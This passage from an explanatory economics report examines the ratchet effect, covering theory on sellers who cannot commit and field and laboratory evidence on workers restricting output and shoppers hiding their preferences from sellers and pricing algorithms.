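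A relationship with no fixed end can be even worse for the seller. Patel and colleagues describe an equilibrium, which they attribute to Devanur and colleagues, in which the seller gives the fish away every day if the discount factor is at least one half. Suppose a buyer values a fish at 0.8 and the seller unexpectedly asks 0.1. If she pays, she gains 0.7 today, but the seller concludes that she is a keen customer and raises the price. If she refuses, she gets free fish from tomorrow on. With a discount factor of one half, those are worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 and so on, or 0.8 in total, so she refuses. Every other buyer would refuse too, so the seller has nothing to gain by asking for money.

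### What the result assumes

This prediction relies on four assumptions: the seller deals with one patient buyer it can recognise, the buyer's value never changes, the seller can't commit, and everyone is sophisticated.

With several buyers, the seller may not be able to act on what any one of them reveals. Devanur and colleagues report a later result by Immorlica and co-authors (2017) that when buyers compete for a single fish each day and all face the same price, the seller can earn a constant fraction of what it would earn with full commitment.

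If buyers draw a new value every day, they have no lasting preference to hide. Patel and colleagues note that a seller who can commit then captures nearly all the gains from trade, because the total of many independent values is easy to predict. They also find that free fish forever is no longer an equilibrium when some buyers are naive.

The remaining assumption, that the seller can't commit, is the one a seller has most reason to change. Even a partial promise helps, such as never raising the price after a purchase, as an annual phone contract does for its term. Buying then no longer leads to a higher price, so buyers with high values are more willing to accept. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Devanur and colleagues find that revenue under this promise grows roughly as the square root of half the number of days, which comes to 6 or 7 over a hundred days.

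This is still far less than 25, because the seller can still cut the price after a refusal, and buyers wait for the cut. Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. Customers who expect a lower price soon won't pay a high one today, so the monopolist competes with its own later offers. In the fish example, suppose each day has a one in 10,000 chance of being the last. A seller who promises only not to raise prices starts at about 0.01, and almost everyone accepts. That seller earns about 100, compared with 2,500 for one who commits to a price of 0.5 throughout.

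A seller does not always do best by promising to ignore purchase history. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination by a Patient Seller* (Bikhchandani and McCardle, 2011) studies a two-period problem in which the seller and the buyer may discount the future differently. If they are equally patient, no policy beats one fixed price. A more patient seller does best by announcing in advance that it will use the history, because the buyer gives less weight to a higher price later. With discount factors of 0.75 for the seller and 0.5 for the buyer, the seller charges 0.483 at first, then 0.542 after a purchase or 0.424 after a refusal. This earns 0.445, slightly more than the 0.4375 from a fixed price.

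In their figures, a lack of commitment hurts the seller more when the buyer is the more patient of the two. With discount factors of 0.75 for the seller and 0.5 for the buyer, the seller earns 0.429 without commitment, about 4% less than with it. With the discount factors swapped, the seller earns 0.317 without commitment, about 28% less than the 0.438 it earns with it.

### Is the free fish a fair prediction?

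The equilibrium with free fish depends on what the seller would conclude if a buyer unexpectedly bought at a positive price. Bayes' rule can't determine that belief because the purchase had zero probability, so the theorist has to choose it, and other equilibria may also exist. Immorlica and co-authors therefore imposed refinements, which are extra conditions meant to rule out implausible equilibria, and found that only the one with free fish survived. Patel and colleagues call these conditions "ad hoc" and describe other equilibria in which the seller does learn and earns nearly as much as it would with commitment. These equilibria exist even when every buyer is sophisticated, but in that case they fail the refinements.

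That objection is weaker when the relationship has a known last day, because Hart and Tirole's result and Schmidt's hold in every equilibrium. Patel and colleagues guarantee the seller a constant share of the commitment revenue only when the discount factor stays some distance below 1, and in their equilibria sophisticated buyers still refuse prices below what the good is worth to them. The disagreement is over how much a seller can learn despite these refusals, and the theory doesn't settle it for open-ended relationships.

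Later work examines how a learner should behave when it can't commit for long. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri (2020) model a firm that may employ a worker indefinitely, where only the worker knows whether he is productive. When both are very patient and productive workers are rare, the firm offers a contract under which productive and unproductive workers behave alike.

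*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) develops a general method for finding the best scheme in such cases. Economists usually search among schemes that ask people for their private information and reward honest answers, but this fails if the person asking can't promise to ignore the answer later. Doval and Skreta treat how much the learner finds out as part of the scheme. It is as if a firm told its true costs to an auditor, who gave the regulator only a rough grade, and the regulator had to decide how rough the grade should be.

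## Do workers hold back when good work raises their targets?

All of these models assume that people hide what they can do whenever hiding benefits them. For much of the twentieth century, the evidence on whether real workers do this came mostly from what workers said about themselves.

### What workers said

Stanley Mathewson, an industrial sociologist, published a collection of accounts of workers holding back in 1931. Charness and colleagues quote one from a large tire factory, where the pieceworkers in one department had raised their earnings to $12 a day. The company immediately cut the rate. After that, the workers assumed the company would pay at most $7 a day for that job and were careful not to earn more, although they could have made far more tires. A woman who had held many kinds of job told Mathewson that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

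*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) describes another of Mathewson's cases. A man who fitted brass plates in a woodworking plant found he could easily beat the usual count. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to match him and the rates would fall. The paper adds that a promise not to cut anyone's rate was little reassurance, because the company could put a new worker on the job at a lower rate or reclassify the job.

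These accounts explain why workers restricted output, but not how much output was lost, because nobody knew how much the workers could have produced. Workers hid their capacity from employers, which also kept researchers from measuring it. A worker who says he could double his output may be right or may be boasting, and a slow afternoon may come from tiredness or bad material rather than deliberate restriction. When Donald Roy worked as a machinist, he could judge his own capacity but not that of the man at the next machine.

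A researcher who wants to measure it needs to see similar people do the same work under terms that won't change.

### Planting trees on land the boss had not seen

Bellemare and Shearer (2014) arranged such a comparison at a tree-planting company in June 2010 (*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*). The company pays its planters by the tree and sets a separate rate for each block of land, because steep or rocky ground slows planting. Normally a manager inspects the block, announces a rate and keeps to it until the planting is done.

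The manager chose two pairs of blocks with matching conditions for the experiment. On the first block of each pair, he announced the usual 16 cents a tree. On the second, he told the planters that he hadn't had time to look at the block properly but thought it was similar to the first, so they would start at 16 cents. He said he would check the counts after two or three days and, if the crew's average was below its average on the first block, raise the rate, including for trees already planted. He didn't say how large the raise would be. The planters did not know that they were in an experiment.

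Only the planters knew how hard the ground was, and they could make easy land look difficult by working slowly. On the longer job, the manager had told the crew to expect ten days of planting. A planter who planted 1,821 trees a day, the average on the matched block, would earn $2,914 in ten days at 16 cents a tree. Suppose the whole crew instead planted only 1,245 a day for the first three days and then went back to 1,821. At 20 cents a tree, the rate to which the manager in fact raised their pay, each planter would earn about $3,296 for less work.

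Bellemare and Shearer estimate that, after allowing for the weather and differences between planters, output fell by 19% over the two jobs together and by 15% on the shorter job, which the manager had scheduled for five days.

The paper gives two figures for the drop in output on the longer job, 39.6% in its results and 30% in its introduction. The crew's average fell 32%, from 1,821 trees a day to 1,245. The higher figure matches the estimated loss of 571 trees divided by 1,443, which is the constant in the paper's regression, not the number the crew planted under the fixed rate. A loss of about a third is therefore the safer reading.

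The 15% drop is less certain. The raw average on the shorter job fell only 6%, from 1,667 trees to 1,565, which could be due to chance. The drop reaches 15% only after adjusting for the weather, which was about five degrees Celsius hotter during the trial days.

The difference between the two jobs is what one would expect if the planters considered how much work lay ahead, since a higher rate is worth more over ten days than over five. Some theorists have proposed moving workers from job to job for this reason, so that nobody stays long enough to profit from hiding how easy a job is. But the longer job also had a smaller crew, with eight people rather than fifteen. When one planter slowed down, the average fell by an eighth of that planter's drop on the longer job and by a fifteenth on the shorter one. Eight people can also agree on a pace more easily than fifteen. Two jobs are too few to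 separate the effect of the time remaining from the effect of crew size.

There are signs that the planters coordinated. On the shorter job, most of the shortfall came on the second day, after they had a chance to talk. On the longer job, they were slow from the first day and slightly slower on the second.

Output on the longer job stayed low even after the manager had raised the rate. The planters averaged 1,650 trees a day at 20 cents, 9% fewer than they had planted on the matched block at 16 cents. They had nothing more to gain by holding back, because they knew the company would go back to fixed rates on later blocks. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have been aiming for a certain income, or may have feared that a sudden jump in output would reveal that they had been holding back.

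A related experiment by Shearer gives some evidence that the planters did not slow down out of resentment at the uncertainty about their pay. *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases* (Amouzou Agbe and Shearer, 2022) describes how the company began with a piece rate well above the usual one and warned planters that it might be cut. They held back while the cut was only a threat, but not after the company had made it, when resentment should have been at its worst. However, the reduced rate was still above the usual one, so the planters may not have had much to resent.

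### Stuffing envelopes under a known ceiling

Outdoor experiments have to compare different pieces of ground in different weather. Cardella and Depew avoided this by having 229 people, mostly of student age, stuff envelopes in a conference room at Texas Tech University. The envelopes held real fundraising letters for the university's alumni association. Each person worked for two ten-minute periods with a break between them, and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period.

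In the baseline condition, the rate stayed at 20 cents in the second period, so nobody had a reason to hold back. People averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.6 in the second, when they had become better at the task. Cardella and Depew used these counts to measure what people could do.

In the individual condition, anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn 10 cents each in the second instead of 20. About three-quarters of the people in the baseline had passed 29. Someone who could finish 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.6 in the second would earn $6.92 and then $4.46 by working at full speed, or $11.38 in total. They would earn $5.80 and then $8.92, or $14.72 in total, if they stopped at 29 in the first period.

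In two further conditions, people were in groups of seven. If four or more passed 29, the rate fell for all seven. In one of these conditions, the group could first talk for three minutes with the experimenter out of the room.

| Whose output decided the later rate | Average output, first period | Finished 29 or fewer | Finished exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (baseline) | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
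| The person's own | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| The group's, no talking | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| The group's, after talking | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

In the individual condition, many people stopped just short of the limit. If the two samples were equally able, about 76% of people in that condition could have passed 29, but only 29% of them did. So roughly three in five of those who had a reason to hold back did, and the others worked past the limit and took the cut.

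When the group's output decided the rate and nobody could talk, people worked almost as fast as in the baseline. Suppose the other six people in a group all work at full speed. The seventh can save the rate by holding back only if exactly three of those six pass 29, which has about a 12% chance of happening. The average worker would give up $1.12 for a 12% chance of keeping $4.46, which is worth about 54 cents, so each worker does better individually by working at full speed and hoping that the others hold back.

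Three minutes of talk brought much of the restriction back, although nobody could enforce an agreement or see how many envelopes the others had finished. Cardella and Depew point out that people were as tempted as before to leave the holding back to others. The conversation may have changed what they expected of each other. If exactly four of the seven agree to stop at 29 and the other three carry on, each of the four has a reason to keep the agreement, because breaking it would lose everyone the rate. If all seven have promised to stop, any one of them could break the promise without consequence.

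The evidence that talking has an effect is weaker than the evidence from the individual condition. When Cardella and Depew compare whole sessions instead of individuals, the difference in average output falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though the difference in medians meets it. They add that workers would probably have found it harder to coordinate against a rule based on the group's total output than against one based on a count of workers.

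The tree planters were in a similar position because their manager looked at the crew's average, and they could also talk to each other, as could the brass fitter and his workmates. When one rate covers everyone, a fast worker who hides his speed mostly protects his coworkers, so they have a reason to make sure he hides it.

Holding back also made workers less productive later, a drawback that wasn't part of the pay rule. In the second period, people in the individual condition averaged 39.8 envelopes, against 44.6 in the baseline. Some of them were earning the lower rate by then, which might have discouraged them, so Cardella and Depew tested another 51 people, who were all paid 20 cents and then 10 cents per envelope regardless of output. They averaged 43.6 in the second period. The lower rate therefore explains about one envelope of the gap, leaving at least 3.8 envelopes, or 9% of output.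 Cardella and Depew attribute the rest to lost practice, since people who worked slowly had stuffed fewer envelopes and had less reason to look for quicker methods. Even so, someone who made 29 and then 39.8 would earn $13.76, more than the $11.38 from working at full speed.

The instructions in this experiment stated the limit of 29, and the cut followed automatically, as it does under a fixed formula for targets, so the learner did not have to learn anything. The tire workers had to work out their own limit from what the company did. A closer test of the theory would have an employer who sees only the output, draws conclusions from it and chooses what to do next.

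### An employer who draws conclusions

Charness and colleagues built that into a laboratory game at a French research institute, with 159 participants recruited from engineering and business schools. Some participants played firms that rent out a food stand on campus, and the others played skilled workers who rent one. A computer played the unskilled workers, who made up two-thirds of all workers. A firm could see how much its worker sold but not whether the worker was skilled.

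In the first week the rent is 15, and a skilled worker keeps 35 after producing a high output or 22.5 after producing a low one. The second stage lasts two weeks, and the firm sets the rent at 30 or 66. A skilled worker who produces a high output in this stage keeps 70 at the low rent or 34 at the high rent. Unskilled workers refuse the high rent because they would lose money. A firm that can't tell whether a worker is skilled does best to ask for 30, which everyone pays, because asking for 66 brings in only 22 on average.

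A skilled worker who works at full capacity in the first week therefore earns 35, then 34 once the firm has noticed the worker's skill, for a total of 69. A skilled worker who passes for unskilled earns 22.5 and then 70, for a total of 92.5.

Participants first played five rounds that ended after the first week. Where each firm had only one worker and each worker only one firm, the skilled workers produced the high output 93% of the time. In the next twenty rounds, which had both stages, they produced the high output 38% of the time, chose the low output 61% of the time, and otherwise turned down the contract. A refusal also showed that a worker was skilled, because the computer's workers never turned down the low rent.

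The fourteen people who played skilled workers in these sessions were sharply divided, which the average does not show. Nine soon settled on hiding their skill and rarely produced a high output after the early rounds. Four produced a high output every time, and one seemed to choose almost at random. In this report's terms, most were sophisticated, but a substantial minority remained naive for all twenty rounds, even though the firms nearly always took advantage of them.

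Charness and colleagues then introduced competition. In some sessions each worker could choose between two firms, and in others each firm could choose between two workers.

| | Skilled workers producing a high output in the first week | Firms asking the high rent after a high output | Firms asking the high rent after a low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one worker | 38% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms for each worker | 100% | 30% | 5% |
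| Two workers for each firm | 88% | 94% | 46% |

With two firms for each worker, skilled workers had no reason to hide their skill. A firm that tried to exploit what it had learned about a worker's skill risked losing the worker to the other firm, which hadn't seen the worker's output but could still offer the low rent. In 174 of 180 cases, a skilled worker who had produced a high output got at least one offer at the low rent. A theory of how competition for experienced workers might remove the ratchet effect had predicted this.

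With two workers for each firm, the skilled workers also revealed their skill, and firms then almost always asked them for the high rent. They had little to gain by hiding it. After a low output, the firm went first to the other worker 37% of the time, and it asked for the high rent in nearly half of cases. A skilled worker who gave up 12.5 in the first week to look unskilled could easily end up with no contract or the same high rent.

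An employer who sees everyone working at full speed can't conclude that the workers trust the terms to stay fair, because they may be working hard only because they can be replaced.

The artificial setting limits how well the percentages apply to real workplaces. Firms could choose between only two rents, and a third of the workers were skilled because a larger share would have led firms to ask everyone for the high rent.

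### Experience with planners

Earlier, *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) studied the planning version of the problem in China. Students played a game between planners and firms, as did managers who had dealt with the situation in their own work.

The participants moved toward pooling slowly and never fully reached it. When Cooper and colleagues multiplied the payments by five, more people played strategically from the start. When the instructions explicitly mentioned planners and managers, the managers among the participants held back more than they did in a neutral version of the game, while students were hardly affected. Experience seems to have helped the managers mainly when they recognized the situation.

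This helps to reconcile the laboratory results with what Mathewson found in factories. The tire workers had already been through a rate cut, but participants new to a game have to work out how the other side will respond, so they tend to start hiding late.

### When the learner has a reputation

Workers in a real firm may also know who sets their targets and how that person has behaved before. In *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete studied sales staff at CCU, a Chilean drinks company. In 2013, before CCU adopted the formula for monthly goals described in an earlier section, its supervisors had discretion over each salesperson's goals. Brahm and Poblete used 25 months of records to estimate how much of the sales above a goal each supervisor added to the next one. The estimates ranged from 13% to 100%, with an average of 60%. Under an average supervisor, a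 salesperson who beat a goal by 10% could expect the next one to be about 6% higher as a result.

In August 2013, the company changed the regional goals for wine and spirits at random, raising one by 15% and lowering the other by 15%. In September it reversed the changes. The experiment covered 53 salespeople in four regions, none of whom knew about it.

Pay depends on the ratio of sales to goal, so when the wine goal falls, each bottle of wine sold adds more to the month's pay. A salesperson who considers only this month should therefore push wine and neglect spirits. But one who expects the supervisor to raise the wine goal after a good month has a reason to sell only enough to meet the lowered goal, which means selling less wine than before.

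The bonuses affected what staff sold, but in opposite directions under different supervisors, so the average mix of wine and spirits did not change. Brahm and Poblete estimate that a 10% rise in the wine goal relative to the spirits goal lowered wine sales relative to spirits by 10.4% under a supervisor who never raised goals after good months, and raised them by 7.3% under a supervisor who added all sales above the goal to the next one.

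The experiment randomized goals but not supervisors, so other differences between teams could be part of the explanation. It also had only nine supervisors. When Brahm and Poblete account for workers under the same supervisor behaving alike, the result is significant at the looser 10% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one.

The records from before the experiment suggest that people take time to start holding back. The newest tenth of the sales staff responded to their goals as if the future did not matter, while the longest-serving staff responded as if it did. The newcomers may not yet have learned their supervisors' habits. They also had less reason to care about the future, because about 60% of them left within a year, compared with 3% of the others. Brahm and Poblete found some sign that learning played a part, but the sample was too small to be sure. Among the tree planters,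 length of service made no difference.

Brahm and Poblete also found that supervisors raised goals more in cities where CCU had a larger market share, and more for beer, of which CCU sold 79% in Chile, than for its other products. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results of the competition experiment. Salespeople with fewer rival employers to turn to have less protection against a supervisor who raises their goals after good months.

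Teachers can face the same problem when their bonuses depend on their pupils reaching a target. Cardella and Depew cite a 2016 study by Macartney that found falls in pupils' performance consistent with teachers holding back effort. This evidence is less direct than the planters' tree counts, because test scores depend on much besides the teacher's effort.

### Where the effect did not appear

In an early two-period laboratory experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), one participant set an output quota and another chose how much to produce. Most highly productive participants revealed their productivity at once. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game was too complicated and lacked a familiar setting to help participants understand it, so they made their own version simple.

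Cardella and Depew also note that the participants who set quotas in Chaudhuri's experiment seldom raised them after a high output. People lose nothing by being open with a learner that doesn't use what it learns, so their openness isn't evidence that they failed to think ahead. Chaudhuri's participants may have been naive, or they may have correctly expected that their quotas wouldn't rise. In a later study with warehouse workers, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond examined how people can miss a real incentive to hold back.

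Allen and Lueck (1999) looked for the ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers, where a good harvest could lead the owner to ask for more next time, and found little sign of it. Cardella and Depew offer two possible reasons. The effect may not matter much in modern farming, or the data may not reveal it, because the analysis assumes that the way new and established tenants are matched with landowners is unrelated to the contract. If owners choose their tenants carefully, comparing the two groups could miss a real effect.

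A more recent study, *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024), raises doubts about the evidence from company targets. It uses nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier researchers, Matějka and colleagues found that companies raise targets after a good year. But managers who had done well also reported that their next target was easier to reach, so they conclude that the ratchet effect did not undermine these managers' incentives. They argue that the usual tests can find a ratchet effect where there is none.

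A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose a manager expected to reach 100, found a better way of working and reached 110. If the company sets the next target at 104 and the manager can do 110 again, the new target is higher than the old one but leaves more room to spare. A researcher who saw only that the target had risen would suspect that the company was penalizing good work.

An easier target does not by itself prove that the incentive remained intact, though. The salesperson in the earlier example, whose target closes 40% of the gap each year, would also find a target of 104 easy if she could now sell 110 every year, yet she keeps only about a fifth of the value of her improvement. The managers' answers show that good years did not leave them worse off on average, but not whether they would have worked harder if their targets had stayed the same.

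Matějka and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, and where managers who did well had more private information about future performance. The second finding is notable because private information gives people something to hide, and the managers who had the most of it were also those whose targets eased most after a good year.

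## Do shoppers hold back when sellers remember what they bought?

Unlike a manager who can see next year's target, shoppers seldom see what anyone else is paying. In 2000, Amazon's customers discovered a price test only by comparing what they had been charged. CNNfn's *Amazon pricing flap* (2000) reported that the company varied the prices of 68 DVDs between August 31 and September 5. Jeff Bezos told CBS News that Amazon had not planned to tell customers. Film fans on an online forum noticed differences of nearly $4. One of them, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, found it strange to charge people more for coming back, and another vowed never to buy from the store again. Amazon refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each, about $21,000 in all, and promised that after any future test every buyer would get the lowest price. Most of these customers responded by complaining, but the man with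 the *Titus* DVD found out what the store would charge a stranger by deleting his cookies.

### Waiting, refusing and hiding

A shopper who expects a better price later can hold back in several ways. She can delay because she thinks the price will fall for everyone. She can refuse a price she is willing to pay so that the seller offers her a lower one. Or she can buy but stop the seller from linking the purchase to her next visit, by checking out as a guest, clearing her cookies or opening a second account.

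A traveler who waits for a sale isn't hiding a preference, because the airline cuts the fare for everybody. Refusing to buy or hiding one's identity helps a shopper only if the seller responds to that shopper's own record, as the ratchet mechanism requires.

Hiding identity can also be worth more than refusing. The buyer who values a fish at 0.8 and meets a seller who expects naive customers gained 0.514 by refusing on Monday. If she instead buys on Monday and the seller mistakes her for one of Monday's refusers on Tuesday, she gets both fish and gains 0.743 in total. We should therefore expect shoppers to conceal purchases more often than they forgo them where they can easily pass for strangers and strangers get a good price.

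### Timing the calendar

The clearest field estimates are of how many shoppers wait for a lower price. *Are Consumers Strategic?* uses data on posted air fares and bookings to fit a model in which some travelers may delay buying because they expect the fare to drop. The estimated share of such travelers is 5.2% at the first quartile of markets and 19.2% at the third, so in three-quarters of markets at least four in five travelers were not timing their purchase.

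The model estimates waiting from booking patterns, so the result depends on its assumptions about how well people foresee fares. It also doesn't measure hiding, since those fares changed for everyone. But timing a fare is easier than hiding preferences from a seller who keeps records, because the traveler only has to notice that fares go up and down. If few people time their purchases, we shouldn't expect many to hide their preferences.

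### What sellers do with a record

*Experimenting With Purchase History Based Price Discrimination* (Brokesova, Deck and Peliova, 2014) put people in the seller's position to see whether sellers respond to such a record. Tolksdorf (2022), in a comment with the same title, repeated one of its treatments in Berlin with 18 participants.

Two sellers stand at opposite ends of a line 120 steps long. Each item costs the seller 50. Buyers are spread evenly along the line, and each pays the price plus 1 for every step to the seller. They buy twice, and the second time each seller can set one price for its own earlier customers and another for its rival's.

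| | Theory, if buyers think ahead | Brokesova and colleagues | Tolksdorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 210 | 138 | 174 |
| Second price, own past customers | 130 | 129 | 150 |
| Second price, rival's past customers | 90 | 114 | 115 |

In both experiments, the sellers charged returning customers more than newcomers, so people in the learner's position used the purchase records. Neither experiment shows how shoppers respond, because a computer played all the buyers.

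Tolksdorf suspects that a wrong fraction in the original experiment's program explains its oddly low first price. Buyers who think ahead respond less to a low first price because they know that the more customers a seller wins today, the less its rival will have to cut its price tomorrow to lure some of them away. If one seller undercuts the other by 8, the boundary between their customers moves by 3 steps when buyers think ahead and by 4 when they are naive. The suspected error would have made the simulated buyers naive, so price cuts would have won more customers than they should have, and theory then predicts a first price of 170 instead of 210. In the Berlin experiment, where buyers did think ahead, the average first price rose over twenty rounds to within 4 of the predicted 210. *On Point Predictions and Reference Dependence in Behavior-Based Pricing Experiments* (Tolksdorf, 2023), the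 published version, keeps this explanation.

The buyers' naivety was therefore probably a programming error, and it is no evidence about human shoppers. The sellers' behavior is still informative. They were told that buyers would look ahead, but they seem to have set prices by trying them out and watching the sales. A learner can adapt to naive customers this way without knowing that they are naive.

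### Refusing a good price

Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, tested refusals to buy in an online experiment with 1,207 Americans. Participants could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in each of up to four rounds, with a new $10 to spend each time. At the end, a random tenth of them received the outcome of one round. The price started at $7, then rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Participants knew that an algorithm set the prices, but most groups did not know that it responded to their own purchases.

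Someone who values the card at $8, with one more round to come, gains $1 by buying at $7 and nothing at the next price of $8. Refusing lowers the next price to $6, for a gain of $2. Someone who values the card at $10 gains $5 by buying in both rounds ($3, then $2) but only $4 by refusing the first time. With one round left, refusing is better only for people who would gain $1 or less by buying now.

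Porat didn't tell participants which round was their last until they reached it. In any given round, some people therefore knew they had nothing to gain by refusing to buy, while others with the same experience still expected more rounds. The table shows the share who bought.

| | Last round | More rounds expected | More rounds expected, and told that buying may change the price |
|---|---|---|---|
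| Round 1 | 34% | 31% | 32% |
| Round 2 | 45% | 29% | 25% |
| Round 3 | 52% | 45% | 41% |

In the first round, expecting further rounds made no measurable difference to how often people bought. By the second round, everyone had seen the price change once, and people who expected to continue bought much less often than people in their last round. The gap in the third round was smaller and could be due to chance. Porat points out that only 60 people in the continuing group could still gain by refusing to buy.

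The right-hand column shows the effect of a plain notice that buying or refusing might change later prices. Porat compares the people who got this notice with people in their last round and finds a gap of about 20 percentage points in the second round, which is larger than the gap without the notice. The notice alone accounts for little of that gap. The informed group bought only about 4 points less often in each of the last two rounds than people who also expected more rounds but had no notice, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. People seem to have learned most of what they used from seeing the price move.

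The notice had a clearer effect on how often people refused a bargain. After the main rounds, Porat asked participants what the card was worth to them, using a procedure that rewards honest answers. Among people whose price was at or below that value, 55% of the informed refused it in the second round, against 24% of the uninformed in their last round. Nobody in a last round had a strategic reason to refuse, so the 24% reflects mistakes and badly stated values. So roughly three in ten informed people offered such a price probably refused it strategically.

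Several features of the experiment made it more likely to find strategic behavior. Porat left out the 24% of people who failed a comprehension test, and the remaining participants saw the price respond within minutes, for the same product every time. The stated values are also rough, since people valued a $10 card at $5.10 on average and many gave exactly $5. The algorithm followed a fixed rule, like the formula for a salesperson's target, and inferred nothing about individual buyers. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn such a pattern, but not that they can work out what a seller will infer from a purchase. Omri Ben-Shahar, who reviewed the project for Jotwell in 2025, asked whether people would do the same with Uber, Amazon and United Airlines.

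Human sellers do draw conclusions, and *Strategic Inattention in Product Search* (Hillenbrand and Hippel, 2017) reports an experiment on buyers who face them. The 192 participants, half buyers and half sellers, played fifteen rounds in a laboratory in Bonn. A product had five features and was worth one euro to the buyer for each feature that matched an ideal only the buyer knew. Before getting an offer, the buyer chose how many search filters to use, from none to five, and each filter guaranteed one more match. The seller saw the number of filters and set the price.

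A seller who sees a picky search can infer that the product will suit the buyer. If sellers charge the most profitable price, a buyer who uses two filters gains 88 cents on average, compared with 72 cents for one who uses none. A third filter cuts the gain to 44 cents, because the seller can then safely ask 3 euros. With all five filters, the product is a perfect match, but the seller charges its full value and the buyer gains nothing.

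Buyers used about 2.7 of the five filters on average, so they held back less than they should have. They used all five in around a quarter of their choices. Sellers raised the price by about 44 cents for each filter used. The same buyers then played against a computer they knew was programmed to maximise profit, and their average fell to about 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best choice. They may have been warier of an algorithm than of a person, or they may have learned from the first fifteen rounds.

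Hillenbrand and Hippel also paired some buyers with the same seller throughout and others with a new one each round. Both groups sometimes rejected offers that would have benefited them, by an average of 35 cents with a permanent seller and 21 cents with a changing one. Hillenbrand and Hippel suggest that buyers with a permanent seller were hoping for lower prices later. This is demand reduction against a human seller, though the difference between the two groups only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. In the version published in 2025, Hillenbrand and Hippel are sceptical about how much shoppers gain from online platforms.

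### Leaving things in the cart

The closest field test of whether shoppers hold back comes from Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment there with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. In March and April 2016, customers who had left a product untouched in their online shopping cart for more than 24 hours became eligible for a discount on it, and a random selection of them received one (Olin Business School, *Olin study*, 2019).

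The seller offered each discount because the customer had hesitated, so this is an example of the ratchet mechanism, not of scheduled price cuts. A customer who worked out the rule could put a wanted item in the cart, wait a day and save money.

Sales of the discounted products doubled on the day of the offer. Over the following month, customers who had received discounts put a larger share of the products they looked at into their carts and paid slightly less for what they bought. *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a 0.41% rise in the share of products put into carts and a 0.02% fall in prices paid. The median discount was 13%, so on a $100 item the original coupon saved $13 and the change in later behavior saved 2 cents.

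Because Alibaba chose the recipients at random, we can be fairly confident that the coupons caused these changes. The shoppers' motive is less certain. Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, told Olin Business School that such discounts were "training the customers to be more strategic". The published paper says only that customers may have wanted more coupons. Customers also looked at more products than before, so they may have added more to their carts partly because they liked the site more. The changes extended to sellers who had never offered a discount, as we would expect if shoppers had learned something about the platform as a whole. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Alibaba decided against a major expansion of the program.

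### Hiding the purchase, or the person

Porat also let two further groups stop the algorithm from using their decisions about whether to buy, starting in the second round. One group made this choice before deciding whether to buy, as with a cookie notice, and the other made it afterwards, as when a customer asks a shop to delete a record. If they blocked the data, the next price stayed the same.

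Participants who bought should have blocked the data to avoid a price rise, and those who refused to buy should have let the algorithm see it. In the rounds where it mattered, the same person was about 14 percentage points less likely to allow the data after buying than after refusing. The difference was 20 points for people who chose whether to allow the data after deciding whether to buy, and too small to distinguish from chance for those who chose beforehand. People may find it easier to see what a purchase reveals once they have made it. But participants allowed the data about four times in five overall, and a rough calculation from Porat's averages suggests that around seven in ten buyers let the algorithm raise their next price when they could have prevented it for free.

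These rights also did not bring back purchases, at least at first. In the second round, 25% of one group and 26% of the other bought, compared with 25% of those who had only the notice. One reason may be that blocking the data only keeps the price the same, whereas refusing to buy lowers it. The person who values the card at $8 and faces a price of $7 gains $2 over two rounds either way, by buying twice and blocking the data or by refusing once. Porat (2026) argues in a theoretical paper, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, that rights of this kind could raise overall welfare, while a duty to disclose the pricing might lower it.

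Sellers can also personalize prices without a purchase history. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) sold people a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning £5. They first had 804 people answer two surveys and say what they would pay, and built a statistical model from the results. They then told about 600 new participants that a model would use their answers to set their price at £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09. Half answered questions about their attitude to risk, and half rated types of film. After answering, anyone could pay 10p to hide their answers and get the middle price. Including the fee, hiding would save 14p for someone assigned the top price and cost an extra 86p for someone assigned the lowest.

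Participants given the risk questions answered seven out of ten differently from people whose answers had no consequences. On average, this lowered the model's estimate of what they would pay. The film group differed on only two questions out of ten and got no benefit, even though how much people liked crime films predicted what they would pay for the ticket better than any single question about risk.

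Bó and colleagues expected people who rated films to buy more privacy, since they could not tell how to game the model. Instead, they bought less, and they more often failed to hide answers that were about to cost them money. People hid information when they could see it was relevant. The comparison is imperfect because only the first sample was representative of the US population, though the analysis adjusts for age and gender.

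Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, studied people who did not know how likely a seller was to get their data. The 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products and a more valuable one that an AI assistant picked using their personal data. Using the assistant carried a risk that the data would leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer a worse split of 100 coins. A comparison group faced the same possible loss at the same odds, but from a plain lottery.

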